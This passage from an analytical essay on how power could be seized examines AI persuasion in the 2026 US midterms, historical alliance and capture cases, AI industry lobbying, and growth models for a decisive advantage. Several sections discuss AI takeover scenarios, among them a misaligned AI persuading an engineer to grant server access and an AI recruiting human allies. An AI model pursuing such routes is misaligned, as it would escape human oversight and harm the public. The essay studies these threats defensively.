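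A company that already runs a popular chatbot can skip the second stage, because its users have already started the conversation. If hidden persuasion shifted votes by the estimated 1 percentage point, it would win 10,000 votes per million users, far more than in either column of the table. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from a loss of 16,000 votes to a gain of 37,000, and it comes from people who were paid to keep chatting. Even so, the experiment is less reassuring about the owners of widely used chatbots than the tiny average effect suggests, and a campaign without its own audience looks much weaker than these companies.

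### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their allies spent heavily on AI in the US midterms, but mostly on advertisements that do not hold conversations. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the $187 million total was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle, which implies that only about $60,000 was spent in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements.

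The count is almost certainly too low. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) describes a search for news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI, which would have missed advertisements in which nobody noticed AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one count carried no disclosure.

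Nobody knows how many votes the advertisements moved. PolitiFact found that one group's AI advertisements about a Texas Senate candidate had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by late June, but that count doesn't measure whether anyone believed them. Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Tadepalli adds that polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective Republican advertising should have produced a late swing toward Republicans. This is weak evidence that the advertisements failed, because Republicans might have done even worse without them, and the polls would already have picked up any effect from the summer. Replacing actors or stock footage with AI makes an advertisement cheaper, but there is no obvious reason it would make it more convincing.

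The chatbots that texted voters were closer to the ones in the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day. One client was Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening. People who work in political texting disagree about whether AI will transform it or just send more annoying messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026).

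### What stands in a persuader's way

The biggest obstacle to persuading people is getting their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls this the difficult part and persuasiveness the easy part. Even people who already use chatbots rarely bring up elections. In one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. Foreign propagandists also struggle to get attention. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence reached a substantial real audience, and that many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But a successful covert operation might never appear in such a report.

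Many people also distrust political AI. In a March 2026 Marist poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them through a person or a chatbot, and found one penalty for trying to persuade people and another for using AI.

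This distrust seems to limit persuasion mainly by keeping people from talking with the AI. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, participants who talked with a chatbot that identified itself as an AI were persuaded as much as those who talked with the same chatbot posing as a human. A disclosure law may therefore reduce the number of people who reply but do little to protect those who keep talking.

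Rival persuaders can cancel each other out. If both parties in a state run the text-message funnel on similar voters, each gains about 850 votes and the margin stays the same. The advantage then goes to whoever decides what the persuaders may do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could favour one side, even if everyone had equal access, by choosing which positions its model will argue for. Downloadable models limit this power because a campaign that a supplier turns away can run one of them instead.

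### The radio priest

In the 1930s Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, had a radio audience that some estimates put at 30 million. In January 1935 the US Senate was about to vote on joining the World Court, an international tribunal in The Hague. Coughlin asked his listeners to telegraph their senators, and tens of thousands of telegrams arrived. The Senate voted 52 to 36 in favor, seven votes short of the required two-thirds majority. Senator Huey Long and the Hearst newspapers had also campaigned against the court, so Coughlin may not have been decisive.

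The next year Coughlin backed William Lemke for president and promised him nine million votes. Lemke got fewer than 900,000, about 2% of the vote. Sending a telegram was easy for people who already disliked the court, but voting for Lemke meant abandoning President Roosevelt, whom many of them admired. Coughlin did best when he mobilised existing supporters to pressure fewer than a hundred people. The petition experiments suggest that AI may have a similar strength.

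Coughlin also depended on radio stations. In 1939 the broadcasters' association adopted a code that restricted the sale of airtime for controversial speech, and he was off the air within about a year.

### One official, one decision

A persuader might not need to win over millions of people. If a minister reads an AI assistant's briefing every morning, the assistant already has her attention and can skip the stage of the funnel that eliminates most voters. Or suppose a committee has rejected a proposal by five votes to four, and the persuader needs to change one vote. If each of the five opponents has an independent 5% chance of changing sides, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

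The 5% comes from Chen and colleagues' paid volunteers, and officials may be quite different. They know more about their subject, hear from advisers and can lose their jobs over a bad decision. But knowledge alone may not protect them much. In the contest with human persuaders, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

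Persuasion also doesn't have to last if it leads to a decision that is hard to reverse. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect of either on a new request, but the charity kept the money. Likewise, if a misaligned AI persuaded an engineer to give it access to a server, the engineer might regret it the next morning, after the AI had used the access. This is a good reason to require approval for such decisions from a second person, ideally one who has not been talking to the same AI.

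### Trust that builds over years

Long relationships might make AI more persuasive, since people listen to friends and doctors more than to strangers. The field experiment only weakly supports this. Participants' trust in the assistant rose a little during the first four weeks. Hidden persuasion then had a larger effect on those who trusted it (0.060 standard deviations) than on those who didn't (0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing.

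In a more worrying part of the same experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant during the first four weeks. In some cases, the assistant had instructions to present social media favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. A familiar assistant can therefore have a lasting influence once the subject comes up. Twelve weeks of paid use is also weak evidence about somebody who has confided in the same chatbot for five years.

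The kind of power that interested Lukes, shaping what people want, would be slower still. Over a decade, an assistant might lead people to care more about convenience than privacy without arguing for a law. A survey about one policy after eight weeks would miss this. However, the difficulty of measuring such an effect isn't evidence that it exists. Repeated audits of a chatbot's answers would detect a company's change to its slant, but not a slant that had been there from the beginning. To find that, auditors would have to compare models from different companies, and they might still disagree about which answers were neutral.

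### Multiplying the laboratory effect by the electorate

The funnel gives a campaign 440 to 850 votes from a million voters. Someone who reads that a conversation with AI changes 13% of minds might instead expect 130,000, which is 150 to 300 times too high. The mistake is worse if the 13 is points on an opinion scale rather than a share of people.

A few hundred votes can still decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But a persuader can rarely know in advance which election will be that close, and an extra 850 votes would not change the result in a state with a margin of 100,000. The winning candidate also holds the power, so the persuader gains only what the winner does in return.

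## Trace the route through human allies and captured institutions

A party too weak to win alone can gain power through people who already have some. It can join a conflict between others and help one side win, or capture a body with legal authority, such as a parliament or a regulator, and use that authority as its own. An AI acting for itself would depend on this route more than anyone, because it can't own property, hold office or sue. AI companies already use this route, though they need it less.

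Allies have aims of their own, so an assessor has to ask at each step what the ally gains, what it fears and whether it can trust the newcomer's promises. Suppose a faction would gain 10 units if it helped a newcomer win and the newcomer kept its word, but would lose 20 if the newcomer used it and then turned on it. If t is the faction's estimate of the chance that the newcomer keeps its word, joining is worth 10t − 20(1 − t), so a faction that can safely stay out joins only if t is above two-thirds. If the faction would instead lose 8 units by staying out, because an old enemy is slowly defeating it, it joins once t passes 0.4, and so may join even when it thinks the newcomer will probably break its word.

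### The conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, in defiance of the governor of Cuba. The Mexica, often called the Aztecs, ruled an empire of several million people from the island city of Tenochtitlan. Many of their subjects resented paying tribute. The Mexica had never conquered the state of Tlaxcala, but they had surrounded it and cut off its salt and cotton.

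Tlaxcala's army fought the Spaniards in September 1519, until Tlaxcala's leaders decided that such fighters would be more useful as allies. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan with Tlaxcalan troops in November and took its ruler, Moctezuma, captive. The city rose against the Spaniards in 1520, after they massacred people at a religious festival. Cortés's forces fled on the night of 30 June, losing hundreds of Spaniards and probably more than a thousand Tlaxcalans.

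The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could easily have destroyed them. Mexica envoys proposed an alliance against the Spaniards, and one Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept. The other leaders trusted the Mexica even less than they trusted the Spaniards. According to later Tlaxcalan accounts, they also made Cortés promise Tlaxcala a share of the plunder and freedom from tribute.

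That autumn smallpox killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor. When the final siege began in May 1521, about 900 Spaniards fought alongside at least 50,000 Indigenous allies, so less than 2% of the army was Spanish. Tlaxcalan porters carried the parts of thirteen ships over the mountains to the lake around the city. Tenochtitlan fell in August. Tlaxcala kept its own government under Spanish rule and received privileges few other cities had, but the Crown eventually demanded tribute.

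The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls it a "blatant falsehood" that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec Empire, because the story leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican fighters, guides and translators. He credits the historian Matthew Restall with identifying the myth in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. A Publishers Weekly review summarizes Restall's view of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war". Another reviewer complains in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004) that earlier historians had already dismantled much of what Restall attacks, which suggests that his view of the allies is less radical than it sounds.

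### Conquistadors as a precedent for AI

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, argues that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He cites Cortés; Francisco Pizarro, who began the conquest of the Inca empire with fewer than 200 men; and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with about a thousand. Their weapons and ships were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo thinks they also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier expeditions. He infers that an AI with a modest lead in technology and cunning might take over in favourable circumstances. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and then find that the advisers were in charge.

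When Kokotajlo first made this argument on a forum, a reader objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Albuquerque, and that even an empire that lost 90% of its strength would still have been far stronger than a few hundred Spaniards. The reader thought that so many deaths would also destroy the chain of command and leave hardly any empire to fight. For a while Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but he dropped that limit after reading three long histories. Events in Mexico give each side some support. Tlaxcala joined Cortés a year before the epidemic, but he lost Tenochtitlan before it and captured the city after it.

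The conquistadors had quite a few failures, though Kokotajlo doubts they had many. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of his expedition are known to have survived. The Mapuche in southern Chile held off the Spanish for more than two centuries. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513, so rival merchants could still use the Red Sea. A fair estimate of a small force's chances would have to include these failures.

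Historians question whether Mexico is a clear case of a small force conquering a large one, since the Tlaxcalans may have been using the Spaniards as much as the Spaniards were using them. Kokotajlo can correctly reply that Spain ended up ruling the country, whoever did most of the fighting, and this should worry anyone who expects to stay in charge by outnumbering a clever ally. But Spain stayed in control partly because ships kept bringing settlers, officials and priests. An AI might fill those roles with copies of itself, but it would need computers that other people own.

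Tlaxcala's leaders had also never heard of a conquistador. Another forum reader pointed to Japan, which had much weaker technology than the Western powers whose warships it faced in the 1850s but still kept its independence. The Japanese had seen what Western powers did in China. Officials today have had many warnings about AI, though warnings may do little for someone who is already losing to a rival.

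### How a parliament gave up its power

Adolf Hitler became German chancellor on 30 January 1933 without a parliamentary majority. Conservatives around President Paul von Hindenburg had arranged the appointment because they wanted the support of Hitler's voters, feared the left and expected to control him. Only two other Nazis joined the cabinet. Franz von Papen, the vice-chancellor, reportedly boasted that he and his friends would have Hitler squealing in a corner within two months.

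After an arsonist burned the parliament building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended basic rights, and police arrested thousands of Communists. In the election of 5 March the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote and their conservative partners 8%, according to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*. Together they had enough to govern, but changing the constitution took two-thirds of the votes in parliament. Hitler wanted that majority to pass the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without parliament for four years, even laws that broke the constitution.

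On 23 March the Nazis kept all 81 Communist deputies and 26 Social Democrats from attending and sent SS troops into the building, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Spectators cheer as Hitler leaves for the Reichstag*. The 94 Social Democrats who got in voted no. The other parties cast 444 votes in favour, including about 73 from the Catholic Centre Party.

The act would still have passed, with about 69% of the votes cast, if either the Centre Party had voted no or the 107 excluded deputies had attended and voted no. If both had happened, it would have got about 58% and failed. Hitler had used force against the excluded deputies and promises to win over the Centre Party.

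The Centre Party voted for the Enabling Act in return for a promise that the government would respect the Catholic Church, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted*. In Politika's *Abdication and political collapse*, the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff tests three common explanations of why the party's deputies gave in. The Social Democrats faced more violence and still voted no, so fear alone can't explain it. The deputies weren't simply fooled either, because their chairman, Ludwig Kaas, had publicly warned that the Nazis wanted a monopoly of power, and a confidential party memo had discussed what happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy. Secret agreement with Hitler's aims doesn't fit the deputies' anguish before the vote, when Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, called the bill the most monstrous demand ever made of a parliament.

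Ermakoff argues that most deputies wanted above all not to stand alone. They were watching each other, like Singh's officers in a coup. Kaas told them that nobody could bear the responsibility of casting an isolated vote. Several spoke against the bill in the party's meeting, but the whole group then voted for it.

The promises did not last. By mid-July 1933 the Nazis were the only legal party. In June 1934 the SS murdered two of Papen's closest aides and put him under house arrest. The act had guaranteed the president's powers and the existence of the upper house, but Hitler's government abolished the upper house in February 1934 and took over the presidency when Hindenburg died that August. Hindenburg could have dismissed Hitler before then but never did. According to the Bundestag, parliament passed only seven more laws, while the government made 986.

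Officials may obey a captured institution when they would not obey force alone. German civil servants who had refused orders from the Kapp plotters in 1920 mostly obeyed Hitler, who was the lawful chancellor and had parliament's approval. If an AI system or company captured a legislature, officials would likewise have a legal duty to obey.

### Capturing a regulator

Industries usually want narrow benefits, such as a rule that keeps out competitors, rather than a dictatorship. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Governments can give them subsidies, fixed prices, barriers against new firms and restrictions on substitute products. In return, politicians want votes and money.

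Stigler's theory explains why a few companies can win a political fight against millions of customers. Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million customers $3 each and earns three companies $50 million each. The customers lose $300 million in total, twice what the companies gain. But no customer will give up an afternoon to fight over $3, while each company could spend $10 million on lobbyists and still gain $40 million.

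In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture than whether an industry likes a rule. An investigator has to state what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation.

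In 2022, for example, OpenAI argued to European officials that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk, as *TIME* reported the following year. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not treat all such models as high-risk. The lobbying shows intent and action, and the law's wording suits the company. But the case does not pass the test on this evidence, because the act also sets separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, other companies lobbied too, and reasonable people disagree about what the public interest required.

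Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, thirteen mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These figures measure what experts worry about rather than how much any law changed, but they suggest that an assessor who looks only at campaign donations will miss most of the likely channels. Regulators may also rely on an AI company's engineers to explain its models, because few outsiders understand the models as well as the engineers do.

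### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited amounts on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million in the 2026 midterms. Of that, $27.9 million came from groups that wanted lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules or attacked the industry. The main industry network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, the largest network on the other side.

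The two networks spent $21.3 million on a single congressional primary in New York, in which one candidate was Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)). Bores lost, but because both sides spent money, the result is little evidence of what either side's spending achieved.

By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one of its races as competitive, the South Carolina Senate race, which it lost. He judges that the industry's groups did poorly while those favouring safety rules "won big". He expects members of Congress to fear the industry less and thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

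The industry clearly did badly, but the election is weak evidence about how much campaign spending matters. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and the three losing candidates backed by Leading the Future were Republicans. The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of its Republicans lost. Party alone explains most of these results, so the safety groups' victories are no stronger evidence than the industry's defeats.

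A high win rate can also mislead. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the PAC had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. If a group with no influence, like Dahl's chameleons, backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin in the other 18 races, it would expect to win 83 of 92, or 90%.

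Money can also influence law without changing who wins. A legislator who expects a super PAC to spend $10 million against her may drop a bill before anyone hears of it, and the super PAC would not have to spend anything. An assessor could ask legislators' staff which provisions they removed for fear of such spending. Leading the Future finished the election with over $20 million unspent, though the losses probably weakened the threat. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, campaigned against AI money after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and won his race for the state senate.

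### AI companies and their governments

An AI company that wanted to rule would first have to get past its own government, which can cancel its contracts, prosecute its leaders and send police to its data centres. A government that wanted to use AI against its own citizens would need somebody to build and maintain the AI, so an AI company could obstruct it too.

A dispute over military use in 2026 tested both kinds of obstruction. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later insisted on using the companies' models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that a private company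 should not decide how the armed forces carry out lawful missions.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included limits similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

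Anthropic could refuse, but it could not stop the government from turning to a rival within hours. One company's principles are therefore a weak check when others will supply the same thing. Still, the government allowed the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's models, which gives a rough idea of how much the Pentagon had come to depend on them.

An alliance between a government and an AI company would remove the obstacle each poses to the other. Suppose a president wants to stay in office illegally and an AI company wants prosecutors to leave it alone. The company could supply surveillance and AI officers loyal to the president, and the president could protect the company from courts and competitors. An assessor may have estimated separately that the government would stop the company and that the company would refuse the government, but neither estimate applies when the two work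 together.

The president and the company would still have reason to fear each other. Once the systems were running, the president could seize the company, and the company might have secretly made the systems loyal to itself. Each might expect to control the other, as Papen expected to control Hitler.

### Why potential allies hold back

For an AI acting alone, the biggest obstacle to winning human allies may be their fear that it will betray them. It could offer an ally money, advice or a new weapon, but no court would enforce its promises. Its developer could also retrain it, so even a sincere AI could not guarantee what it would do next year. It might build trust by delivering its side of a deal first and trading in small steps, but that works only while both sides expect to need each other again. An ally whose help is about to make the AI unstoppable has the least reason to expect the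 AI to keep its promises afterwards.

The AI would also have to trust its allies, any of whom could report it. The most promising recruits are those who feel they are losing anyway, as the Tlaxcalans did when they allied with Cortés. For an AI, these might include a government losing a war or a company close to bankruptcy.

Rival elites have reason to expose a deal, since they may lose their positions if it succeeds. They are less likely to expose it once each hopes for a separate bargain. Elections let voters remove captured politicians, as long as the next election takes place and voters know what happened. Journalists can inform them, and can also warn possible allies about how a newcomer treated earlier allies. Courts can suspend an order within weeks, but only if officials obey the judge.

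These obstacles can also fail together. The decree issued after the Reichstag fire let the Nazis shut down newspapers and arrest opponents before the March election. By the time the Centre Party had to decide how to vote on the Enabling Act, the press was no longer free, many opponents were in custody, and Hindenburg was supporting the government.

### Giving the newcomer all the credit

The usual error in assessing this route is to attribute what the allies did to the newcomer's brilliance. Cortés would probably have died in 1520 without the Tlaxcalans, who would probably have stayed under blockade without the Spaniards. If an assessor credits each side with everything that would not have happened without it, both get credit for the whole victory, so the victory cannot be treated as a measure of Cortés's skill alone.

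Anyone assessing an AI takeover plan should list the people whose help it needs and ask what each would do if the AI were slightly less convincing. If the plan needs five groups and each has an independent 50% chance of joining, it succeeds about 3% of the time. A more skilful AI that raised each chance to 70% would succeed about 17% of the time, which is more than five times as often, but it would still usually fail. The AI's odds could be much better if the groups follow each other, as the Centre Party's deputies did.

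## Allow for opponents, delays and physical limits

The obstacles described so far mostly stayed the same. For example, a bank checked identities, a colonel waited to see what other colonels did, and a utility kept its manual switches. But real opponents respond, as when rivals copy a successful AI, governments change laws and defenders repair their software. AI also gets better at overcoming what previously stopped it. An actor's chances therefore depend on how far ahead it is, how long it can keep that lead and how much it can do in that time.

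### What three months are worth

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. The forecaster Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that even this small gap could become dangerous once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Each month would then bring much more progress, so a company a few months behind would have a far weaker system.

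Suppose the amount of useful work a company's AI can do doubles every year. A company three months ahead of its rival then has 2^(3/12), or 1.19, times the rival's capability. If capability instead doubles every month, the same three-month lead gives the company 2³, or 8, times the rival's capability. Once growth slows to one doubling a year, that ratio falls back to 1.19 within three months.

Nobody knows whether growth will become that fast. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, much depends on whether doubling the research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each improvement provides enough extra AI researchers to produce the next one, until some other limit stops the process. Otherwise, the process gradually stops on its own. Estimates from past research are compatible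 with either outcome.

Cotra worries that the police and the army might end up with only the leading company's AI to protect them from the leading company's AI. The company could sell them systems that were secretly loyal to its chief executive. It could also sell nothing and use its best AI to develop weapons. She suggests two legal requirements:

- Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally.
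- They would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them differently.

An outside body would have to check both. Cotra is less keen on trying to keep several companies equally advanced, because a closer race leaves less time for safety work and governments could hardly control the gaps between them precisely.

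An obvious drawback of compulsory sale is that it would put the most dangerous models on the market. Binder (2026) recalls in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that, days after Claude Fable 5 was released in 2026, the US government temporarily restricted its export because of its hacking abilities. A rule that made companies sell their strongest models would conflict with restrictions like this.

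The export controls also support an objection to Cotra's scenario, that a government would step in long before a company could overpower it. A reader who commented on Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) similarly considers a private company less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. This objection is strong if officials notice in time, but they may not if the company keeps its best model to itself and they have to rely on what the company tells them. Nationalisation would also give the leading AI to people who already command an army, so it might only change who holds the power.

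### What a decisive advantage needs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological or other lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The lead would have to stay secret or grow too fast for anyone to react, because opponents who saw it coming could seize the company that held it, cut off the company's supplies or go to war. The holder would also need chips, energy and machines that the people it was overpowering could not withhold.

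No country can currently make advanced chips alone. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and most of the best chips come from Taiwan. Forethought notes that other countries could threaten to withhold essential components, or to go to war, unless the leading country shared its AI.

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, just by growing faster than everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility with a model in which larger economies grow faster, because they can turn more output into more AI and robot workers. If Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k a constant, its size after t years is

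Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output, and k is set so that its output initially grows at 6% a year and the rest of the world's at 4%. The leader's share reaches 69% after ten years and 86% after fifteen. The formula gives the leader infinite output within seventeen years, so it can't hold for long, but it shows how a lead could widen without any further advantage.

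The same formula puts a leader with less than half of world output at a disadvantage. The United States produces about a quarter, and the combined economy of the other countries would outgrow it if they traded freely with each other. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share above half, and points out that the US and its allies together already produce more than half.

Copying is a more serious difficulty. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to places that already have workers and factories. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology, which would mean blocking many profitable sales. A group that had already seized the government might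 make that effort, as might a bloc of allies acting against authoritarian countries.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* also examines whether an early lead compounds or erodes. The RAND model behind it tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it and their hardware. An actor can be ahead on one and behind on another. For example, a country with the best AI model but few power stations might lose its lead to one with a slightly worse model and plenty of electricity.

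### Machines that build machines

If robots could build more robots, power stations and chip factories, the leader would no longer depend on other people. Binder uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast such an economy could grow without new inventions. If machines did all the work and nearly all output went into building more machines, physical production would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the owners reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months.

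MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar figure with a toy example. Suppose automated factories could double their number in two years if all of them built new factories. If only three-quarters of them do, doubling takes about 2.5 years.

These rates apply only once the automated economy exists. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Few useful robots exist today, and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double.

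In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep itself running and growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. He notes that delivery robots and driverless cars have spread far more slowly than their early success suggested. He adds that robots still have poor hands and break down often, and that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra replies that robots mainly lack a good enough mind to control them, and that a capable AI could recover lost know-how by reading and experimenting.

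Lee's experience is good evidence about machines that human engineers have to improve and human managers have to deploy, but weaker evidence about what happens when millions of AI engineers do that work. Even so, for Cotra's forecast to come true, the AI would have to be developed and a huge amount of construction completed within a decade, and on Binder's figures the construction alone could take much of that decade.

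An AI might not need to wait until it was fully independent of human workers. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society whose workers wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doubts people would tolerate this, and thinks the AI would need tens of millions of them. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work.

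Slow construction weakens the case for a decisive advantage in two ways. First, when industry doubles once a year, a three-month head start gives the leader only 19% more factories, even if its software is eight times as capable. A two-year head start gives it only four times the production. Second, the leader can't keep the work secret, because power stations and robot factories take years to build and are visible from space. Investors would also want a share of the profits, since by Binder's estimate a $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks.

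Cotra mentions that a superintelligence might get around this by designing tiny machines that copy themselves and need no factories. But it would first have to discover how to make them, which would also take time.

### How much faster can a better mind work?

A scientist who has thought of the right experiment still has to run it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to study how far intelligence can speed up research when every test takes a fixed time. An agent tests ideas one by one. Some ideas are useful, many lead nowhere, and some become available only after earlier discoveries. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available idea instead of picking at random. Luuk compares an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) with a highly intelligent one (β = 0.9).

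If a share r of the available ideas is useful, the chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. When half the ideas are useful, the intelligent agent succeeds 95% of the time and the ordinary one 55%, so the intelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. When 5% are useful, they succeed 90.5% and 14.5% of the time, and the intelligent agent is 6.2 times as fast. Its advantage can't exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, however rare useful ideas become.

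The full simulation gave these average times to finish:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Highly intelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with most of the knowledge in place | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with many dead ends | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital research from little knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital research with compulsory approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical research from little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
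| Physical research with compulsory approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

On the easy task, the intelligent agent had little room to do better than the ordinary one. Adding dead ends raised its advantage to 7.5, mostly because the ordinary agent got slower. In physical research, where each test took 100 times as long, the intelligent agent kept its advantage but needed about 90 times as long as in digital research. Approvals slowed it proportionately more than the ordinary agent, because it wasted little time elsewhere.

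The numbers depend heavily on Luuk's assumptions. The limit of 9 follows from the choice of 0.9 and 0.1, and the intelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast as one that picked almost entirely at random. So we can't use the simulation to estimate how much faster a superintelligence would be than human scientists. The simulated agent also can't design a quicker test, invent a better instrument or talk an official into skipping an approval, and Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster. The more reliable finding is that intelligence helps only by avoiding unnecessary tests, unless it changes how people do the testing.

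MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably happen within a decade, even allowing for slow experiments. Mathematics and computer science need few experiments, simulations can replace some experiments in other fields, and millions of AI researchers could plan the remaining ones with extreme care. In their basic model, that much progress requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, and they expect AI to increase it at least ten-million-fold.

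Their conclusion is less secure than that margin suggests. In a footnote, they try a model in which extra researchers increasingly have nothing to do but wait for results. In that model, even a ten-million-fold increase makes progress only about 30% faster than a century in a decade requires, without accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. They admit that the case then "no longer seems clear". Their disagreement with Luuk is therefore largely about how often more thinking can replace an experiment, which probably differs a lot between fields such as software and medicine.

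### Organisations that change slowly

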